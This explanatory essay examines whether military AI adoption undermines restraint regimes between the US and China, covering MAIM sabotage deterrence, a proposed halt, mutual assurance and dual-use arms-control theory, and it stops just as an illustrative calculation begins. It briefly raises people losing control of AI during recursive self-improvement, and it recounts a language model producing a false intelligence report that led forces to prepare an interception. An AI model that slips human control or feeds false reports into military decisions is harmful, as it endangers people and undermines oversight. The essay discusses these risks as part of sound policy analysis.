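# Military AI adoption and mutual restraint between rival states

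## What do restraint-based AI regimes ask of states?

Military AI adoption is the introduction of artificial intelligence into armed forces for work such as intelligence analysis, logistics, planning, cyber operations and weapons guidance. The United States and China are both doing this, and their companies build most of the world's leading AI systems. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several plans for getting such rivals through the arrival of far more powerful AI without a war, and many of these plans rely on mutual restraint. A restraint-based regime is an arrangement, agreed or enforced by threats, to prevent rival states from making a bid for dominance, which is an AI project intended or likely to give one state lasting power over its rivals.

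The proposals differ mainly in whether they restrain states through a threat of sabotage, a negotiated limit, or mutual assurances. All of them would let a state keep building AI into its army and economy while abstaining from something else, and its rivals would need a way to know that it had abstained.

### The security dilemma and the decisive lead

The underlying worry is much older than computers. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which argues that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid a rival's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the Admiralty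 intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain objected that the ships could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thought the British were right about that but often failed to see how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mostly on what a state stands to lose if it trusts a rival and the rival cheats. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it watched its neighbours closely and claimed a right to interfere in their affairs. The dilemma is also less severe when defence is easier than attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

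Powerful AI could put every state in Austria's position. Governments might come to fear a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Discussion of this advantage usually centres on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the advantage depends on the size of the gap between rivals, not on who reaches superintelligence first. If one country got there a week before another, and the other's systems stayed nearly as good, being first would make little difference.

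The usual explanation of how a gap might open between states is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work. Critics note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state whose AI did its research without human help could scale up that research until a lead of a few months became insurmountable. The state could then design new weapons faster than others could field countermeasures.

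It is uncertain whether such a lead would be decisive against a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI will deliver neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile shield. The defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and keep its command systems off any network, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike. This argument seems to me to hold up against most of the more dramatic scenarios, but it doesn't guarantee stability, which, as Karl Mueller observes in the same collection, depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to act whether or not it is right.

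[Correction to the paragraph above: the garbled sentence beginning "This seems to me-proof" should read "The argument holds against most of the more excitable scenarios, but it settles less than it appears to."]

That motive can lead to preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have gone to war for this reason before, but gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival, and it is hard to picture one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and the paper suggests that clear evidence of runaway recursive self-improvement in a rival's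 laboratories could lead a state to take a similar risk.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes this motive for attack as given and describes how it could deter bids for dominance. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to begin. The threatened responses form an escalation ladder from espionage through covert sabotage to open attack. Rivals should explain the rungs to each other beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a low rung for a high one. MAIM is one part of a wider strategy that also calls on states to stay competitive, including by bringing AI into their armed forces.

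The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side keeps enough weapons safe to destroy the other in response to any attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to act first, against a project that has not yet hurt anyone. MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, while nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack. There is a Cold War precedent for protecting vulnerability on purpose. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that neither side could hope to escape retaliation.

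In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence, a nuclear attack, and the near-certain response to crossing it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, and that vague lines can deter too. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear reply, and no rival has tried to find out. The point about proof is good, but the one about vagueness is weaker, because a state that retaliates responds to an event, while a state acting preventively has to rely on its interpretation of a rival's research programme.

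A second objection is that a state threatened with sabotage has little reason to give up its project, because it would lose about as much by stopping as by carrying on and being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, which would reveal its intentions. MAIM is therefore useful for obstructing projects even where it fails to deter them, though this is a more modest claim than the original one.

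Delaney has tried to put numbers on the argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives about 70% to China's expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, 60% to its then delaying American development by at least six months, and 60% to the United States backing down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

So he sees roughly a one-in-four chance that the dynamic will operate at all. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how an argument's conclusion can be less likely than not even when each step is plausible.

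### Visibility, sabotage and breakout time

Even if the dynamic operates, its stability depends on three conditions, according to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, and they regard a sabotage regime as at best a step towards one.

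Visibility is how well states can observe each other's AI projects. The ability to sabotage is whether they can stop the projects they detect. Breakout time is how long a state needs to advance in secret from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The time needed to detect a breakout plus the time needed to stop it must be less than the breakout time.

Training that needs many thousands of specialised chips is fairly easy to detect and disrupt, but a dangerous advance might come from a small amount of further training on an existing model, which could give a rival almost no warning. Sabotage may also become less effective with use, as each side fixes the vulnerabilities that the last attack exposed. States must also secure their models well enough to keep terrorists from stealing them, but not so well that a rival government can't monitor them. States could give each other more time to respond by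 admitting observers, as they did with the reconnaissance flights of the Open Skies Treaty, or by dismantling data centres so that a breakout would take longer.

Estimates of the breakout time vary widely. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, which sets out the conditions for deterrence, treats a clearly communicated red line as the trigger for a response. The shorter the breakout time, the earlier states have to set that line, and an earlier line covers more activity that a state might be pursuing for ordinary reasons.

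### Negotiated limits

Restraint-based regimes ask states to agree on what nobody may build. Some proposals would let training continue if it is declared and audited, while others would stop it above a certain scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight designs for international agreements. Five would audit declared training runs, either by checking cryptographic proof of what the chips did or by rerunning part of the work, and four would require an authority's approval before training begins.

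MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of a halt. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used (FLOP). Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict some research, because better algorithms can make up for less computing.

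Under the draft agreement by Scher and his colleagues, people could keep using the AI they already have, but the United States would give up its technological lead. Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. Their draft still relies on threats, since the coalition could disrupt a forbidden project if other pressure failed. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect threats to come first, with fear of sabotage leading wary states to accept inspection.

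### Mutual assurance

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. He fears that a standing threat to strike over ambiguous evidence would leave both sides watching each other with near paranoia.

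Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers anyone total power. If he is right, a state has time to respond and little reason to attack. But if recursive self-improvement can open a decisive gap within months, a pledge of this kind would fail when it was needed. Mazarr does not think promises would be enough between governments that trust each other so little, so he also proposes better intelligence on rival programmes, continued investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and measures to help society and its AI infrastructure withstand attack.

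The limited agreements between Washington and Beijing so far are closest to assurance. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and further work on military crisis communications, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions. This agreement does not limit how capable either country's AI may become. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side explained how human control would work.

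### Sorting a rival's activities

Whether a state is considering sabotage, carrying out treaty inspections or relying on a pledge, it must examine what its rival is doing with AI and decide which activities are tolerable.

Under MAIM, the clearest case of a forbidden activity is recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research. It differs only in degree from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, and the difference lies inside a laboratory. The MIRI draft uses a numerical threshold, which is clearer, but its inspectors must still establish whether a given set of chips is running an existing model or training a new one. Mazarr's scheme has no threshold. He wants the United States to keep up by investing in developing and applying AI, and to show by its restraint that it does not mean to subjugate anyone. Chinese analysts would have to decide which of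 those purposes a particular American programme served, and American analysts would have the same problem with Chinese programmes. None of the three schemes forbids armies to use AI, so a military programme counts as tolerable until an observer finds a reason to think otherwise.

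## Where does military adoption conflict with restraint?

The conflict is easiest to see in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend both restraint and military adoption. In the chapter on competitiveness, they treat the spread of drones in warfare as close to inevitable and say states should be able to mass-produce them. They also advise states to use AI in military command and offensive cyber operations. In the chapter on deterrence, they ask rival states to distinguish destabilising AI projects, which states may sabotage, from acceptable uses, which states should leave alone.

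Elsewhere the paper lists superweapons that a state might develop with very advanced AI, including an AI cyberweapon and next-generation drones. The paper therefore recommends early forms of two of the weapons it warns about.

They also explain why armies are unlikely to hold back from adopting AI. In a passage about people ceding authority to machines, they observe that a force without AI would be no match for one that had it. They reject a moratorium on dangerous AI partly because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. If that demand would make a moratorium fail, it must also make the restraint they propose instead somewhat harder to maintain.

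### The argument in steps

The case that adoption undermines restraint has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Mutual restraint works only if states can recognise a rival's bid for dominance.
2. They have to recognise it mainly from outward signs, such as purchases of chips, new data centres and new weapons.
3. Military adoption produces many of the same signs.
4. Competition makes adoption hard for any state to forgo.
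5. Therefore, adoption erodes mutual restraint.

Recognition matters because a deterrent threat has to come with a credible promise not to punish a state that complies. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A government that expects sabotage whether or not it makes a bid has little reason to abstain.

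Outward signs are poor evidence of a rival's AI progress or intentions. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Arnold also doubts that chips and data centres are enough to measure progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it unlikely that external signs alone can show whether computing power is serving a civilian or a military purpose. Spies and inspectors could find better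 evidence, so this problem applies when states have only outward signs to rely on.

How closely military adoption of AI resembles a bid for dominance depends on what an army adopts. A factory making cheap drones looks nothing like a laboratory where AI systems design their successors. AI for military command is more ambiguous. Software that sorts reports or compares plans is not such a bid, but it may run in data centres whose chips could also train a new model.

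Military adoption is hardest to reconcile with restraint in offensive cyber work. A model that can read unfamiliar software, find a flaw and write code to exploit it has many of the skills that AI research requires. MAIM also gives states a reason to build such models, since a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's data centres needs a way into them. Mueller notes that carrying out a military threat requires the ability to attack effectively, which may itself create a security dilemma. Under MAIM, each side would be developing an early version of one superweapon to stop the other from acquiring the rest.

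Recent wars support the premise about competition. Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helping Ukraine slow Russian advances. After seeing those wars, few general staffs will choose to delay adoption.

Adoption can cause false alarms, but a real bid for dominance would also require it. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to pass through factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. He suspects that the most important military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient. Lonergan finds that proposals to deter superintelligence assume that a state able to develop it will also manage to integrate it into its forces. An army that has reorganised itself around AI would be better placed to turn a research lead into power,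 whatever its government intends.

### Contradiction, tension or cost

The two pieces of advice are logically consistent, because a state could field drones while keeping humans in charge of its AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja also worry less about any particular weapon than about how quickly one state could produce new ones. On that view, drones that both sides have need not threaten either side's survival.

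Adoption might even support restraint. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that rivals would have less reason to sabotage each other if both were confident that the gap between them would stay small. By this argument, adoption by the weaker side would help keep the peace because it narrows the gap, but adoption by the leader may widen it.

The objection that adoption and restraint conflict in practice is harder to dismiss, and the conflict should grow as adoption spreads. An intelligence agency can study a handful of military AI projects one by one. Once a rival army uses AI throughout its intelligence work, planning, weapons and cyber operations, the agency has far more activity to explain, and a bid for superintelligence is easier to hide. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a state moves towards superintelligence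 so gradually that its rival never finds an obvious moment to object. Military adoption makes this problem worse by giving the state an acceptable reason for each step.

Adoption can also interfere with the sabotage itself. Delaney warns that because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, the victim may see the attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended. AI that repairs software could also make sabotage too difficult. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards as dangerously unstable.

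Intelligence analysts are adopting AI too, and the resulting errors can be serious. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. That spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. This happened without anyone mistaking anything for a bid for dominance. A single case can't show how often such errors happen, but this one shows that a false report about a rival can lead to preparations for the use of force. Lonergan is more hopeful that AI could help states judge each other's capabilities and intentions and so make deterrence more effective, but only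 if the algorithms are reliable and the data have little bias. The report on the Chinese ship did not meet that standard of reliability.

On a milder reading, states can manage the conflict. Much military AI is mundane. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whom Lonergan cites, expect it to be most useful for organisation, planning and logistics, and a rival has little reason to sabotage a better supply system. Mueller adds that most measures to protect AI infrastructure provide little offensive power, and that better tools for tracing cyberattacks seem entirely desirable. States could adopt such tools first and accept closer scrutiny of other military AI. That seems workable for logistics and perhaps for most drones, but much less so for offensive cyber operations, where secrecy is essential and a general-purpose model may serve several purposes.

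### Could a bid for dominance succeed?

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt the assumption made so far that a bid for dominance is worth fearing. AI may improve without a sudden jump, so that no country gets far ahead. A country that falls behind could steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. And a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its arsenal to retaliate even against a state with better AI.

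Hendrycks and Khoja put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They think a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large it was or how long it would last, and so would hesitate to risk relying on it. The gap could still widen suddenly, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to with intelligence recursion, and a state attempting such a recursion would presumably use models that outsiders could not test.

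Fearon doubts that even a large lead would be enough. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and America's far greater weaponry and wealth have not forced it to disarm. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger party can throw the other. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. He expects a state facing a near-perfect missile shield to find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as smuggling small devices into the enemy's country.

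This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will let one nuclear power conquer another, but it doesn't cover every kind of dominance. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital, or territory belonging to a country without nuclear weapons, and he discusses how better targeting might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Delaney distinguishes an advantage large enough to defeat any rival from one large enough to do so with negligible harm to the state that holds it. An American government with only the first kind of advantage might still decide that disempowering China wasn't worth the risk to a few American cities.

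A state may also want to stop a rival's project that has no chance of giving the rival dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that people could lose control of AI systems during a recursion, which would endanger the developer's allies as well as its rivals. Even if Fearon were right about everything, there would therefore still be a case for some form of restraint, though the case for treating a rival's military build-up as a step toward dominance would be weaker.

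### Acting on belief

But governments have to act before anyone can settle this dispute, and Mueller observes that stability depends on what their leaders believe. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger may be a long period in which rivals can't tell how capable each other's AI has become.

Missile defence offers a precedent, because fear of an advantage that the United States didn't have was apparently enough to prompt an expensive and dangerous response from Russia. The United States has never had anything close to a perfect shield, but according to Fearon, Russian worries about American defences, and about the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, seem to have contributed to Russia's development of new delivery systems. One of them is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could strike without passing through a missile shield.

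An exaggerated view of AI could work the same way. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mueller has advised Washington not to oversell what AI can do for its armed forces, though he admits that the government's voice is small beside those of companies and individuals seeking investment. A Chinese analyst who hears American executives promise superintelligence and then sees the Pentagon buy AI may connect the two, even if the purchases are for scheduling maintenance.

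A rival may not interpret military AI adoption as a bid for superintelligence. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to follow close behind, copy what works and use it better. Leaders with those beliefs would see American military AI as a conventional threat and respond with military AI of their own. Adoption would then feed an ordinary arms race, which is still harmful, but it would not provoke attacks on research laboratories. How much adoption conflicts with restraint therefore depends partly on how seriously governments take superintelligence. MAIM works only if they take it very seriously, because a state won't threaten to stop a bid for superintelligence that it doesn't expect.

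### Is this a problem with every AI race?

In a general answer to critics such as Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the development of advanced AI rather than MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies would spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them even without MAIM. Without cooperative measures, states might attack too early or on bad information. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. MAIM would at least give these governments an escalation ladder, continuing talks about red lines, and ways to verify what the other side is doing.

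This is a fair answer to the complaint that MAIM creates the problem of visibility, because anyone who rejects MAIM still has to explain how rivals would cope with a race they can't observe. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about adoption, because *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends adoption. The paper presents MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist between the major powers and insists that it is not advocating attacks. But its chapter on competitiveness is advice, and the paper can't attribute the effects of its own advice to the nature of AI.

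They could reply that armies will adopt AI whatever anyone recommends, and their own account of competition supports them. If so, the advice does little harm. Mistakes about adoption may still do more harm under MAIM than in an ordinary arms race. A government that misreads a rival's programme typically buys more weapons in an arms race, but under MAIM it may sabotage the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of such sabotage as governments grasp what is at stake. That would make it easier to act on any judgement, including a mistaken one. The escalation ladder offers some protection, since a state that begins with espionage may discover its error before it uses missiles, if events move slowly enough.

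Wildeford and Delaney endorse the strategy's emphasis on competitiveness, but they also list preventing the use of AI for offensive purposes among the steps that might help to uphold MAIM. That step is hard to reconcile with a recommendation to build AI into cyber offence.

### Other kinds of restraint

A negotiated halt depends less on reading a rival's intentions, because the MIRI draft limits training by scale, regardless of the model's purpose. The difficulties are inspection and political support. Brundage suggests that monitors could account for most of a country's computing power and reduce the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. Armed forces would have the best excuse for keeping their chips unaccounted for. A military that relies on AI will also want better AI, so each year of adoption could increase the number of powerful people with a reason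 to oppose the halt.

Mazarr's scheme of mutual assurance has the opposite strengths. AI adoption makes it harder for each side to tell what the other's programmes are for, but a wrong inference should do less damage when both have promised not to attack. The promise has to be believable, though, and Mueller warns that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions and to trust actions over words. Rivals would therefore tend to doubt a government that pledged restraint while filling its armed forces with AI.

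The conflict is probably mildest under the approach Frelinger and Mueller favour, making America's AI industry resilient enough to discourage attack without disrupting its progress. If both countries could expect to withstand sabotage and recover from a rival's breakthrough, neither would have to rush to judge the purpose of every military programme. However, resilience does not require either country to give up a bid for dominance.

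## Why is it hard to tell AI adoption from a bid for dominance?

Nearly every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses. Rockets can carry satellites or warheads, and a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. States have limited some of these technologies by treaty but have failed in every attempt to limit others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe trace the difference to two properties of the technology, distinguishability and integration.

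### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends partly on physical form. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, but a dangerous microbe looks the same whatever its owner wants it for. Distinguishability also depends on whether the military version needs its own production line, whether armies deploy it differently from civilians, and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other, since slow conversion gives rivals time to notice.

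Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Technologies with many uses and a low unit cost tend to spread furthest.

Low distinguishability between military and civilian uses makes violations harder to detect, so an observer needs more information from better spying or from inspectors. But if the technology is highly integrated across the military and civilian sectors, inspectors who come to check one thing will see others. A team checking a civilian factory for armed drones would learn how the country could produce all kinds of military drones, and perhaps some trade secrets too. Vaynman and Volpe use both properties, distinguishability and integration, to predict how likely arms control is.

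| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects. Example: long-range rockets after 1970 | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. Examples: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects; states need intrusive inspections of a narrow activity. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects, a "dead zone". Examples: cyber weapons, satellites after 1970, drones after 2006 |

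Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. They count 23 as strong support, one as moderate support and five as neutral. They assigned these ratings themselves, and at least one looks generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no treaty limits them, but few governments are likely to have wanted such a treaty.

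The individual histories are more persuasive than the score. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. Washington asked for inspections, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the space rockets had grown larger and the missiles had moved into underground silos, so American analysts could tell them apart. Washington stopped demanding inspections, which made it easier to agree on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change to these differences between the rockets and missiles, and argue that better satellites had little to do with it.

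Satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons as their uses grew. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American officials were confident enough of recognising an orbital weapon that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 included no verification. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In three rounds of talks that failed, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans denied that it was one but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Meanwhile, armies had come to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies were using them for shipping and surveying. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much.

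Adoption contributed to the problem in that case, since satellites became harder to inspect as more of the armed forces came to rely on them. Drones and biotechnology also moved into the dead zone as they developed. A technology's place in the table can therefore change, and widespread military use can worsen it.

States accept inspections much more readily when a technology is not closely integrated with the rest of their military, as with nuclear technology. A civilian enrichment plant is hard to distinguish from a military one, yet states accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because a tour of a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried that Moscow would use the inspections for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would show the Soviets that Bonn was not building a bomb, giving Moscow less reason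 to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of a military purpose would be inside the software, and states would fear that showing it to a rival would expose other forces and products that use the same methods. This is an extrapolation, because their cases leave out technologies that only improve other weapons or do support work, such as microprocessors and communications, and much military AI is of that kind. They say most of the omitted technologies would fall in the dead zone and have no treaties, but concede that states had little to gain from limiting them. In 2023 they called the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable, which is stronger than the evidence allows. But in the later collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose that leading states and companies make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, much as missiles became visibly different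 from space rockets.

The 2023 paper also suggests regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. Rivals would watch for harmful acts and respond to them. Vaynman and Volpe admit that the response would come only after the damage, which may be tolerable for a cyberattack or a drone strike. This approach would not work against a bid for decisive strategic advantage, because a rival that waited for the harm would have lost the ability to respond.

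### How states hide and reveal their aims

Volpe had earlier worked out the idea of distinguishability for nuclear programmes, asking what would happen if new manufacturing methods such as 3D printing made bombs easier to build. The answer depends on how those methods affect observers' ability to tell an energy programme from a weapons programme. If nobody could tell them apart, every new reactor would look like a threat, and rivals would have strong reasons to arm or attack early. If the difference were obvious, countries could expand nuclear power without alarming anyone, and a state that wanted a bomb would stand out.

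Most real nuclear programmes fall somewhere between clearly peaceful and clearly military. A state seeking a bomb can use this ambiguity as cover, at least for a time, while a state with peaceful aims faces suspicion it can't easily dispel. The peaceful state can try to reassure its rivals by accepting limits and inspections, depending on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, leaving its facilities open to attack, or bringing in an outside power to guarantee its promises. These measures are convincing only to the extent that a state seeking a bomb would be unwilling to take them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on a similar measure, since it requires states to keep their AI projects vulnerable.

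A new technology can also make a programme easier to observe. A 3D printer works from digital files and may record what it makes, so a supplier or inspector with access to those records might learn more than they would from a conventional workshop. The same could be true of AI if someone outside the programme is allowed to see the logs, since the machines it runs on can record their activity.

### Where the ambiguity arises in AI

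*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. GPT here stands for "general-purpose technology". Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, argues that distinguishability changes across four stages, which are a model's inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment.

Inputs are the hardest to classify. Hickey rates the distinguishability of data as low and that of algorithms as very low, partly because a finished model fits in a small file that is easy to move unseen. Computing power is rated slightly higher, at low to medium. A large training run uses a lot of electricity and water and gives off heat, which satellites and sensors might detect, but the same chips can simulate the climate or a war. Military equipment in the field often needs sturdy chips more than fast ones, which can help an observer identify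 military use, but not when an army uses ordinary data centres for intelligence analysis or weapons research.

Hickey doesn't give capabilities a fixed rating for distinguishability, because it falls as models become more general and learn more about sensitive fields. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Adapting it may take only fine-tuning, a short period of further training on specialised data that costs far less than building the model. Distinguishability also falls when outsiders are unsure what a model can do, and armies usually test their models in secret.

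A rival's aims are easier to judge once a model becomes part of a working system. Hickey rates military hardware as highly distinguishable and software as moderately so. A missile interceptor has a limited range whatever software guides it, which can help a state show that its aims are limited. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that could protect against Iranian missiles but would do little against Russian ones, which made it less alarming to Moscow. A general model gives less reassurance, because software that predicts the path of one kind of missile may learn to predict others.

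How easily an outsider can tell military from civilian AI at deployment depends largely on how much the systems differ. A drone needs quick reactions from a small onboard computer, while an office assistant can use a large model in a distant data centre. Planning and research have no such natural division. Hickey suggests comparing a percentage gain in civilian capability with the resulting percentage gain in military capability. The closer the ratio is to one, the less an outsider can learn from the civilian label. He thought the ratio was low in 2024 because models were too unreliable for most military work. The false report about a Chinese ship that an analyst produced with a language model in 2026 suggests that armies no longer wait for complete reliability.

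### The distinction that matters

Hickey argues that states have to separate civilian from military activity before they can separate offence from defence. That order makes sense for most weapons, and it is hard to say what "offensive" would mean for chips and data. But restraint-based regimes depend on a different distinction, between adopting AI and bidding for dominance.

An AI project's military or civilian status can mislead rivals about whether it is a bid for dominance. Before the First World War, Germany could easily identify British battleships as military, and the dispute was over their purpose. With AI, a company could attempt intelligence recursion without any military involvement, while an army could fill a data centre with models that schedule truck repairs. Even a perfect test for military use would therefore flag the army's project and clear the company's.

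The four features that Vaynman and Volpe use to judge whether civilian and military uses can be distinguished also help in comparing adoption with a bid for dominance. The two are nearly identical in physical form, since both need large numbers of advanced chips. Their development overlaps, because an army that wants better planning software and a laboratory that wants to automate research may start from the same model. Conversion can also be fast, because chips used to answer soldiers' questions one day could help train a new model the next, at least if the data centre has suitable equipment.

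Patterns of deployment are more promising, because an observer could in principle learn a good deal by asking who uses a data centre and for what. Adoption needs users, such as clerks, pilots and factory managers, and it tends to leave evidence such as contracts, training courses and complaints. A recursion, in which AI systems do the work and pass the results to other AI systems, needs hardly any users.

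Hickey proposes separating the running of existing models from the training of new ones, which would partly help rivals tell adoption from a bid for dominance. Modern training methods make this separation difficult. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting problems and receiving a score, so much of the training consists of running the model. A data centre running models on programming exercises might be serving customers or training a new model.

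The theory also applies differently to different restraint-based regimes. A negotiated halt poses problems of both detection and disclosure, since states would have to admit inspectors to places where their armed forces use AI. Under MAIM, a state can threaten sabotage without asking its rival to disclose anything, but it still has to detect the rival's bid for dominance. If it can't do so from outside, the usual remedy is inspection, which military AI adoption has made harder for the inspected state to accept.

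### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how adoption can change an observer's judgement even if the rival's intentions stay the same. The numbers are purely illustrative.

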